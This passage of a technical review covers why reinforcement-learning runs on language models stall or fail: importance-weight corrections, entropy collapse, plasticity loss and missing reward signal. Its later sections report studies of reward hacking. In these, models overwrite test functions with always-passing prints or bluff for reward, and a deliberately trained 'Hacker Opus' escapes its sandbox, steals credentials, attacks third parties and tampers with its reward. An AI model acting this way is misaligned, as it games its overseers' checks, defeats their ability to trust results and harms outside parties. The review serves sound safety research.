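Using importance weights takes less work than rebuilding the software, but results vary with how developers apply them. Qi and colleagues found that capping each token's weight only postponed collapse, while discarding whole answers with large weights prevented it. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that capping each token's weight was the only version that prevented collapse in their experiments.

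Long answers make the choice between bias and variance harder. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, and Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If each token multiplies the bound on the variance by 1.001, 8,000 tokens multiply it by about 3,000. Capping or discarding extreme cases controls the variance but brings back some bias.

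Zhong and colleagues came closest to the matched run by both capping token weights at 2 and discarding answers whose total mismatch was too large. They could judge the result only because they had a matched run to compare it with. Most developers don't have one and would have to choose the limits by trial and error.

### Which part PPO's clipping can handle

Policy lag is the classic off-policy problem. It arises whenever game agents train on older samples, and researchers used capped importance weights to counter it long before they trained language models this way. It can occur without a value network, so it can break GRPO runs that avoid the deadly triad. Starting from a pretrained model did not prevent it in any of these experiments.

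PPO's clipping was meant to handle stale samples, but it works only if the ratio is measured from the weights that generated them. Marek and Ryabinin trained successfully with PPO when the generator received new weights every 64 steps. Li, Zhou and Lan saw PPO fall to zero accuracy under similar staleness. They had measured each ratio from the trainer's weights just before the batch, not from the older weights used to generate the answers, so clipping could not account for the lag that had already built up. Their method measures the ratio from the generator's weights, and with it the same 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 31.7% accuracy.

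The numerical mismatch is new to language models. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO failed with a quantised generator. Fresh samples do not remove the mismatch, because the same generator produces them. An asynchronous run with a low-precision generator has both stale samples and numerical mismatch. When Li, Zhou and Lan combined the two, the mismatch stayed as large as it had been alone while the staleness kept growing, so each needed its own correction.

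## Whether a pretrained model can lose the ability to learn

Even with fresh samples and matching software, a run's reward curve can flatten for two different reasons. The network may have lost plasticity, so that it no longer fits new targets well, as happened in game agents with many dormant neurons. Or the policy may have become so deterministic that all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward. This is a common result of entropy collapse, and it leaves no signal to learn from even if the network can still learn. Resetting neurons may restore plasticity, but restoring the signal requires more varied answers or different prompts.

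### Plasticity loss in long pretraining

The clearest evidence that language models can lose plasticity comes from ordinary next-token training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) reports on eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of each of seven other languages in turn, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. They reset the optimiser at each change of language, which rules out stale Adam averages as the cause.

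For the larger models, Vietnamese at first became easier to learn with each cycle. Eventually it became harder for all eight. The turning point $T$, counted in tasks of 5 billion tokens, followed

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8, so size postpones the loss without preventing it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a turning point after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it predicts about 9 trillion. Both predictions go well beyond the largest model in the study, though they agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with 1 billion parameters fine-tuned worse after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

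Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary.

The turning point marks when further pretraining stops helping, which can be long before the model learns worse than it did early on. For the model with 27 million parameters, the formula puts the turning point at about 90 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion for the model to learn Vietnamese more slowly than it did after its first cycle.

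The study did not test reinforcement learning. An RL run also involves far less text. Even if every answer in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had reached the final limit of 65,536 tokens, the total would have been about 0.35 trillion tokens. But the number of tokens may be a poor guide to the risk, because RL keeps changing what the network has to fit, and changing targets were the main cause of dormant neurons in game agents.

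### Feature rank and dormant neurons after pretraining

Researchers have measured feature rank during language-model RL and have not found a general collapse. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, used effective rank, which counts how many directions the network's hidden states use:

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

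Here $p_j$ is the $j$-th singular value's share of the total. Each singular value measures how strongly the states extend in one direction. Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10, while a split of 90% and 10% between two directions gives 1.4. During GRPO on 8,000 mathematics problems, the effective rank within each answer rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model, although both improved at the task. The effective rank across a whole set of test problems tended to rise with accuracy. Since these runs were successful, they don't show how effective rank changes when training fails.

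*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the features of different inputs are often very similar and compared this to rank collapse. It argues that this similarity makes updates raise the model's confidence in whatever it sampled, which would connect the network's features to falling entropy. Similarity alone doesn't show that RL caused it or that the network has stopped learning. Even in game agents, feature rank is an imperfect substitute for directly testing whether a network can still learn. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) found that the ability to fit new targets declined steadily but feature rank did not.

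Nobody appears to have published a count of dormant neurons during PPO or GRPO training of a language model. The nearest measurement is in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of dormant neurons rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps. In a Qwen model of the same size, it rose from 15% to 44% by step 40 and then fell unevenly to 26%. When the researchers periodically averaged some of the weights with their starting values, the final shares were 17% for Llama and 13% for Qwen.

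They also trained a Llama model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the remaining data, and its mathematics scores never caught up with those of a normal run. This looks like lost plasticity, because the preference pairs still supplied a training signal. But the model may also have forgotten useful knowledge while overfitting the first batch.

Dormant neurons don't prove that a model has lost plasticity either. In experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model went dormant. Yet the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant neurons did not increase after the fifth cycle.

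### How equal scores erase the signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same, because every advantage is then zero. With eight answers and a success rate of $p$ on the prompt, the chance of such a group is

$$(1-p)^8+p^8$$

With eight answers per group, half of all groups contain only wrong answers at a success rate of 8.3%, and 85% do at 2%. On easy prompts with a success rate of 98%, 85% of groups contain only right answers, but this is harmless because the model has little left to learn there. With 16 answers per group, half of all groups still contain only wrong answers at a success rate of 4.2%.

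An average success rate over many prompts can hide a missing learning signal. If a model always solves one fifth of its prompts and never solves the rest, its average is 20%, but no group of answers to the same prompt provides a signal. Entropy collapse pushes a model towards this state, because a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt is either always right or always wrong on it.

The problem is older than GRPO's popularity. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward varies little across the model's answers. The reason is visible in the policy gradient for a single prompt, where $V$ is the average reward:

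$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If almost every likely answer gets the average reward, the first factor is nearly zero, even when that average is low. In three of seven text tasks, Razin and colleagues found many prompts where T5, an older language model, got low rewards with almost no variation. RL improved the model's rewards on these prompts much less than supervised training did.

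A model could also fail on such prompts because it never samples a good answer. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each input, then rewarded a label outside that set. RL made very slow progress, while supervised training from the same weights quickly reached the maximum reward. The network could evidently still learn, so the RL objective caused the slow progress.

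In a simplified model, RL provably needs at least on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ steps, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs on the order of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. Ignoring constants, when $\sigma = 0.01$ RL needs at least 10,000 steps and supervised training needs about 5. On the text tasks, a short period of supervised training before RL helped, but higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not. On one task, 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

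### Trading entropy for performance

In 2024, Razin and colleagues thought that language models were unlikely to become nearly deterministic except in extreme cases. Longer RL on reasoning tasks soon made this common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in many runs, after which performance levelled off. They fitted test performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with

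$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, and performance cannot exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. A June 2025 summary of the work reports that in the first 200 updates, about one twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and models made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula predicts nearly the same share of the gain from a 73% drop in a model that starts at an entropy of 0.37, the value that *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports for its model before RL. The curve is almost straight at such low values, so performance rises nearly in proportion to the drop in entropy.

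Entropy falls because RL mostly strengthens tokens that the model already prefers. If an update changes the score of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$, entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02, while raising the unlikely token's score by 0.1 increases entropy by about the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

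Two of their remedies act on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov blocks the gradient for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks and come from *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training software verl.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
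| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Ordinary clipping also affects entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping updates from good answers lowers entropy, while clipping updates from bad answers raises it. This is partly because a relative limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. With an upper limit of 20%, a token from a good answer that starts at 1% probability is no longer pushed up directly once it reaches 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Developers can therefore preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit, as He and colleagues did in their stable runs, or by tightening the lower one.

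However, in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six RL methods on two Qwen2.5 models and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training but still scored 61% and 71% on a mathematics benchmark. Wrong answers tended to have higher entropy than right ones, so entropy can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. For example, if right answers have an average entropy of 0.3 and wrong ones 0.5, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.42 to 0.34 without making either kind of answer less varied. But all the trained models that the researchers could assess used a narrower range of correct solution methods than before RL, so some of the lost variety was useful.

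Remedies for entropy collapse do not prevent every failure. In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers ran to the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around this time, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. The missing signal explains why the model did not recover, but something else must have started the decline. Verma's *What Broke & Why* also describes a Clip-Cov run that did well early and later collapsed to very short answers.

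### Too much supervised training before RL

A little supervised training can give RL the variation in reward it needs, but two studies from June 2026 found that too much makes RL less effective. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for one to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows averages over three seeds. The peak during RL comes from tests with 20 answers per problem, and the last column comes from a test with 128.

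| Supervised epochs | First-token entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

A developer who chose the version with the best single-attempt accuracy before RL would have picked the one that did worst after it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap between the first and last versions is 32.5 points at the peak but 4.4 points in the larger test.

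In one run that started from the version trained for 5.8 epochs, pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. Aphale and Liu calculate that 85% of groups then gave no training signal. They describe a loop in which low entropy makes the answers nearly identical, so their rewards no longer differ and the policy can't improve.

Their own figures support only part of this account. Before RL the model succeeded 18.7% of the time, which would leave only about 19% of groups without a signal, so missing signal is unlikely to have started the decline. The answers also still varied at step 200. Pass@10 was 17.6%, about what ten independent attempts with a 2% success rate would give, whereas identical answers would have kept it near 2%. By step 400 pass@10 had recovered to 33.1%, so the model could still learn from the groups that had a signal. The 85% is also an estimate based on accuracy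 on 40 test problems, not a count of training groups.

Aphale and Liu restored entropy with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over all tokens during supervised training, but the model still did poorly in RL. Label smoothing raised pass@1 before RL to 60%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of groups would lack a signal. Yet pass@10 peaked at only 21.4% during RL, the lowest result in the study. Lost plasticity alone doesn't explain this, because a network that could no longer change would have stayed near 60%. RL seems to have damaged a capable model, unless the tests before and during RL were not comparable. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not help either.

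Aphale and Liu also trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which succeeded on 35% to 41% of attempts before RL. At those rates, very few groups lack a signal, and all four versions improved slightly. This fits the missing-signal explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the same kind of failure plasticity loss in the other June study, *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 but barely changed accuracy. RL then raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 7.9 points for the model trained for 2 epochs, but by only 4.9 points for the one trained for 32.

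The over-trained model had larger gradients during RL, but its weights moved less. A lack of signal would have produced small gradients, so this result suggests a different problem. The gradients may have pointed in conflicting directions from step to step, in which case Adam's averaging would have cancelled much of the movement, but the study did not test this explanation.

To repair the over-trained model, the researchers averaged its weights equally with those of the base model, then reset the few neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their base values. This lowered the average score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4 but raised the score after RL from 14.9 to 17.5. Averaging alone raised the score after RL to 17.0, matching the model trained for two epochs. The treatment helped RL, but it both raised entropy and undid much of the change in the weights, so it's unclear which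 of these mattered. The problem was much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use tools, where heavier supervised training lowered the average score after RL from 53.8 to 52.5.

### How to tell lost plasticity from lost entropy

The two causes are confused partly because researchers use the word "plasticity" when discussing both. *When RL Fails after SFT* defines plasticity as a model's ability to improve through RL. By that definition, a missing signal would reduce plasticity even in a healthy network. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes keeping entropy above a minimum as a way to maintain plasticity, and Aphale and Liu present entropy collapse as a symptom of plasticity loss.

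But low entropy and loss of plasticity can each occur without the other. In the theory of Huang, Jiang and colleagues, RL stalls even though there is no shared network whose plasticity could decline. The game agents of Moalla and colleagues had high entropy even though their networks had lost much of their ability to fit new targets.

Most of what researchers call plasticity loss in language-model RL is probably lost entropy or a lack of reward differences. Both have been measured in RL runs. Direct evidence that a language model has become worse at fitting new targets comes mainly from long pretraining of small models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long RL run in which programming scores dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. Progress resumed after the researchers reset the reference model and the optimiser's averages. Neither reset changes the policy's weights,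 which suggests that the network could still learn. Heavy supervised training before RL is the strongest candidate for a real loss of plasticity, because the large gradients and the failure of label smoothing are hard to explain by a missing reward signal alone.

A direct test would use supervised learning to train copies of the stalled model and its starting model on correct answers to a new kind of problem. Both copies would get the same amount of data, much as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. If the stalled copy learned just as quickly, its plasticity would be intact. If it learned more slowly, the network itself would be at least part of the cause, since every example in supervised learning supplies a signal.

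Overconfidence could distort this comparison, because a model that gives the correct token a tiny probability starts with a very high loss. Researchers could first rescale the two models' output scores so that their entropies match. Halving the scores, for example, turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into about 91% and 9% without changing the network's features.

A second test would keep the stalled weights and restore the learning signal by continuing RL on prompts that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. At those rates, all eight answers would get the same score in at most 17% of groups. If reward then rose at the usual rate, the model had stalled for lack of signal. If it did not, and the supervised copy also learned slowly, lost plasticity would be the better explanation. No published study appears to have run both tests on the same stalled language model.

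## Sudden turns to reward hacking

A developer can spot a stalled run from its flat reward curve, but has to look at the policy's behaviour to notice a turn to reward hacking, because the reward holds steady or rises. The best-known examples come from game and control agents, where a slightly more capable agent sometimes behaved completely differently from a weaker one trained on the same reward.

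### Capability thresholds in agents trained from scratch

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for training and scored each agent on a true reward that it was not trained on. They varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew. With four of those five, it fell sharply past a certain size, a drop the researchers call a phase transition.

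In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller policies merge and slow the other cars a little. Larger policies stop their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but anyone in a stopped car has an extremely long commute.

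The COVID case is less clear-cut. Larger policy networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting early, which the proxy reward leaves out.

A proxy that usually agrees with the true reward does little to prevent reward hacking. The two were strongly and positively correlated in most of the tasks, including tasks where hacking occurred.

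These thresholds are model sizes. Each point on the curve is a separately trained agent, so the sharp drops don't show that any single run changed suddenly. The closest evidence of change during training is a Riverraid test that varied the length of training. True reward rose with the proxy and then declined, but Pan and colleagues did not report a sharp break.

### Detecting a policy that has changed

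The researchers also tested whether a developer could catch a bad policy without measuring true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains a trusted policy that people have judged acceptable and a set of unknown policies, each labelled acceptable or problematic. A detector runs an unknown policy and, in each state that policy reaches, measures the distance between its action probabilities and those of the trusted policy. It then takes the mean or range of these distances.

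The table gives the percentage chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
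| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60 on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The benchmark is also very small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises a detector's score by almost five points.

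A second measure, the F1 score, combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best threshold, the same score that flagging all ten policies would give.

Distance from a trusted policy is an imperfect sign of reward hacking, because a policy that finds a better legitimate strategy also moves away from the trusted one.

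### How smooth learning can look sudden

A sharp turn doesn't need a sharp cause. The AI safety group Geodesic showed this in July 2026 with a toy model that has three possible actions. Each action $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the scores determine the probabilities $p_i$. Under the exact policy gradient,

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the action and $\bar r$ is the average reward. An action therefore gains in proportion to its advantage and to how often the policy samples it. A rare action gains slowly even if it pays best.

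Suppose failing earns a reward of 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve 80% of the tasks, and hacking always earns 1. The policy starts by failing 79% of the time, working honestly 20% and hacking 1%. The average reward is 0.17, so the advantage is 0.63 for honest work and 0.83 for hacking. Multiplying each advantage by the behavior's share gives a push of 0.126 for honest work and 0.008 for hacking. Honest work therefore grows first, and by the time it reaches 90%, hacking has fallen to about 0.8%, even though its reward is higher.

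A policy that has almost stopped failing might produce 0.5% failures, 98% honest work and 1.5% hacking. Its average reward is then 0.799, so honest work has an advantage of only 0.001, while hacking has an advantage of 0.201. The log-odds of hacking over honest work rise by about 0.002 per unit of time. When no failures are left and honest work and hacking have equal shares, the log-odds rise by 0.1 per unit of time, fifty times as fast.

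Failures keep hacking from gaining on honest work, because turning failures into successes mostly strengthens the more common kind of success. In this example, hacking starts to gain only when the share of failures drops below about half the share of hacking. Once failures are gone, the log-odds of hacking rise at a rate of $0.4\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its share, the same pattern as for the rare answer in the discussion of KL penalties. Hacking takes about 150 units of time to go from 1.5% to 10%, but only 66 to go from 10% to 90%. The reward and the learning rule stay the same throughout. Reward would plateau near 0.8 and then climb again, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

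Geodesic stresses that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. It has one task, three actions and no shared network. It also has no KL penalty, which would stop the policy at the penalised optimum, before hacking took over completely.

Reflection AI, a company that trains open-weight models, has tested nearly the same rule on a language model. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-odds $L$ of a behaviour with share $\pi$ change at the rate

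$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of answers, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. The company fitted this constant on one run and measured everything else before RL began. Across 318 runs, forecasts from a related equation for the reward itself had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains on each part of the reward, compared with 0.46 for forecasts based only on the model's pass@k.

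This is good evidence that the rule describes how quickly rewarded behaviour grows. The evidence on unwanted behaviour is weaker. Reflection AI reports that the equation correctly predicted whether different reward functions would strengthen or suppress certain unwanted behaviours, such as needless formatting, but gives no overall accuracy for those predictions.

### What the starting policy decides

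In the toy model, the starting share of hacking mainly determines when the turn comes. With no failures, hacking takes about 1,660 units of time to reach 10% if it starts at 0.15%, and about 150 if it starts at 1.5%. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 66 units in both cases. A rarer hack therefore makes the turn come later and look more sudden, since the climb takes up 4% of the total time rather than 30%. Lowering the starting share only delays the hack, because under exact gradients the action with the highest reward always dominates eventually.

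The starting policy also influences which hack the model finds. If two hacks earn equal reward, training reinforces the initially more common one more strongly, so its lead grows. Geodesic proves that the ratio between two equally good best actions keeps growing as long as some worse action remains. The same holds for two motives that lead to the same rewarded action, so a model that completes tasks to help and one that completes them to score well could look identical throughout training.

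Real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance also matters. With small batches and a high learning rate, some of Geodesic's simulated runs learned to hack from starting points where the exact gradient would have produced honest work over the same number of steps. Chance can also keep a model from learning a rare behavior. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a model that should occasionally switch from its usual tool to another. When the switch was rare, RL kept rewarding the usual tool and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the other tool by a quarter to a half. The same base model could learn the switch with one group size but not with another.

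*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements, from 325 RL runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset. The onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same training setup.

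These results qualify the toy model without contradicting its basic rule. The researchers built a simulator that tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other answers for each problem, and lets the outcome on one problem affect the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset for unseen recipes on the larger model were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. The distribution of onsets is therefore fairly predictable, at least for problems from the same pool, even though the starting rate alone predicts the onset poorly.

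Differences between model families are also large. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports trouble getting RL to produce hacking at all, despite a dataset of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models do not easily generalize hacking across problems. In the researchers' fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did so much more readily. But hacking came to dominate many of the *SimHack* runs, which also used Qwen3 models, so the available loopholes must matter as well as the model.

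*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured hacking on a coding test that was not part of the RL training. The rate rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after RL for Qwen3-8B, and from 4% in the base model to 41% after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The paper concludes that RL actively triggered hacking in Qwen3-8B, but the rate was already 3% before RL, so RL could have amplified existing behavior.

### Turns measured step by step

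Showing that a turn was abrupt requires measuring behaviour during the run. Wu and Tang (2026) did this in *From Rebound to Remedy* for Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion). The models were trained with GRPO to solve programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested their code, although no prompt suggested it. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 for passing every test.

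All five runs of each model went through the same three phases:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the model's own code failed.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with limited success.
- After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and hacking took over.

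This is the clearest case of a late and rapid turn in a language model, and it recurred across random seeds. It differs from the toy model, where hacking gets the same reward throughout and only becomes more common. Here the early hacks got little reward, and the turn came once the models had found a version that worked.

Wu and Tang also tested what causes the sudden turn to hacking. They capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models turned to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never turned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did.

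These interventions show that hacking takes over sooner when honest reward is scarce, as the toy model would predict. If honest work had a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.8, hacking's lead in reward would triple, and hacking would grow three times as fast from the same share. In GRPO, the pressure to hack should come mostly from hard problems. A hack gets no advantage on a problem that the model always solves, because it scores no higher than an honest answer, but it may be the only answer in the group that scores on a problem that the model never solves honestly.

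A turn can also begin at once, without a plateau. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. The claim that it follows earned $b$ even without a proof. The claim that it does not follow earned $r$, but only with a complete and correct list of everything that does. When the statement did not follow, the model could therefore bluff for a certain $b$, or answer honestly and earn $r$ with probability $p$. To a first approximation, honesty should survive if

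$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

In seven conditions, including two code models and school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run that started above this threshold. In three runs that started at a ratio of 0.92, meaning that an honest attempt was initially worth 92% as much as a bluff, honesty fell from about 94% to between 4% and 15% by step 40, then partly recovered. At that ratio, a complete switch to bluffing would have raised the reward on these puzzles by less than a tenth, which a developer watching the reward could easily miss.

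The models could still tell the cases apart. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations before RL, using an easier version of the task. In the models that ended up bluffing, the classifier still ranked true and false statements correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs, although most of the false statements now fell on the wrong side of its original cutoff.

Two reward schemes that initially gave honest attempts the same average reward could also lead to opposite outcomes. On the easier version, with the ratio at 0.95, four runs rewarded honest attempts only when a checker accepted them. The share of honest attempts fell at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four other runs rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, and all four collapsed into bluffing. With the checker, honest attempts earned more reward as the model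 improved, and they overtook bluffing before they had died out, whereas random rewards gave the model no incentive to improve.

The starting model's skill matters for the same reason. On the harder version, none of the three runs at a ratio of 0.92 ended mostly honest. When the researchers first trained the model with a reward for only valid proofs and lists, its success rate rose from 66% to 77%. It then stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs under the same rewards as before. The prior training had raised the expected reward for honest work without changing the reward for bluffing.

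### Hacker Opus

The most serious reported effects come from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and two Anthropic colleagues deliberately trained a model the size of the company's Opus models with large-scale RL on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They consider the result, which they call Hacker Opus, a plausible picture of what an ordinary training run could produce if developers made no great effort to prevent hacking.

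Hacker Opus learned to hack its training tasks, and the behaviour spread to tasks it had not trained on. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it was told that its internet access was real and that it was not permitted to target outside systems. It attacked a third party anyway, even after describing that party's systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

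Hacking spread well beyond the training tasks, but mainly to situations that also seemed to be graded. In evaluations without a clear grader, or without a harmful action that would score well, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task, and they describe the model as seeking reward within the episode. This makes the hacking hard to detect, because ordinary tests of behaviour often have no visible grader.

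The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the training on hackable environments is a likely cause. But that comparison alone can't separate the effect of rewarding hacks from that of a large amount of further RL. A control model trained for equally long on environments without loopholes would separate them.

Qi, Wright and colleagues demonstrate a large change in behaviour, but comparing two checkpoints does not establish that it was abrupt. Hacker Opus may have changed within a few steps or become steadily worse throughout the run.

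### The goblin habit

Reward can amplify a harmless trait in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time, but a larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation.

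Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that personality. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

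The habit also spread to prompts that this reward never covered. During training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This spread resembles the interference between mathematics problems. Later supervised training may also have contributed, because its examples included some of the models' own outputs, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins.

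The comparison of rewards is good evidence for why the habit grew, though OpenAI reports no run in which it removed that reward and changed nothing else. Even a slight preference for a rare word, applied over many updates, is enough to make it common.

OpenAI's account shows no abrupt change during training. The company writes that the habit "crept in subtly", without the failed evaluation or spike in a training metric that usually points to a fault. Its usage figures compare successive models, so a gradual rise during training could look like a jump at release. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had begun training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign.

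## Experiments that separate the effect of pretraining from that of the task

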